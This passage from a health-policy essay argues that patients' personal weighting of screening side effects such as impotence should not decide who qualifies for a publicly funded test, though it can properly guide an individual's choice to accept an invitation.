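One objection is that anyone who wanted the test would learn to say that side effects do not bother him, and nobody could check. Interviewing each man about his weights might also cost more than a blood test. A deeper problem is that the second man, who has the same medical need as the first and has paid the same taxes, could reasonably complain if the state refused him a test because he minds impotence more. It would also be inconsistent to use the first man's own weights to justify his test but public weights to measure the losses of the patients who lose out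 when the service pays for it.

These objections justify keeping personal weights out of decisions about who qualifies for a public programme. They do not apply to a man deciding whether to accept an invitation, because he has no reason to lie and takes nothing from anyone by declining. If the men who most dislike the side effects decline, those who attend will gain more on average than a model with public weights predicts. This requires men to understand the harms before choosing, but the trials of decision aids suggest that many people attend breast screening without understanding overdiagnosis.
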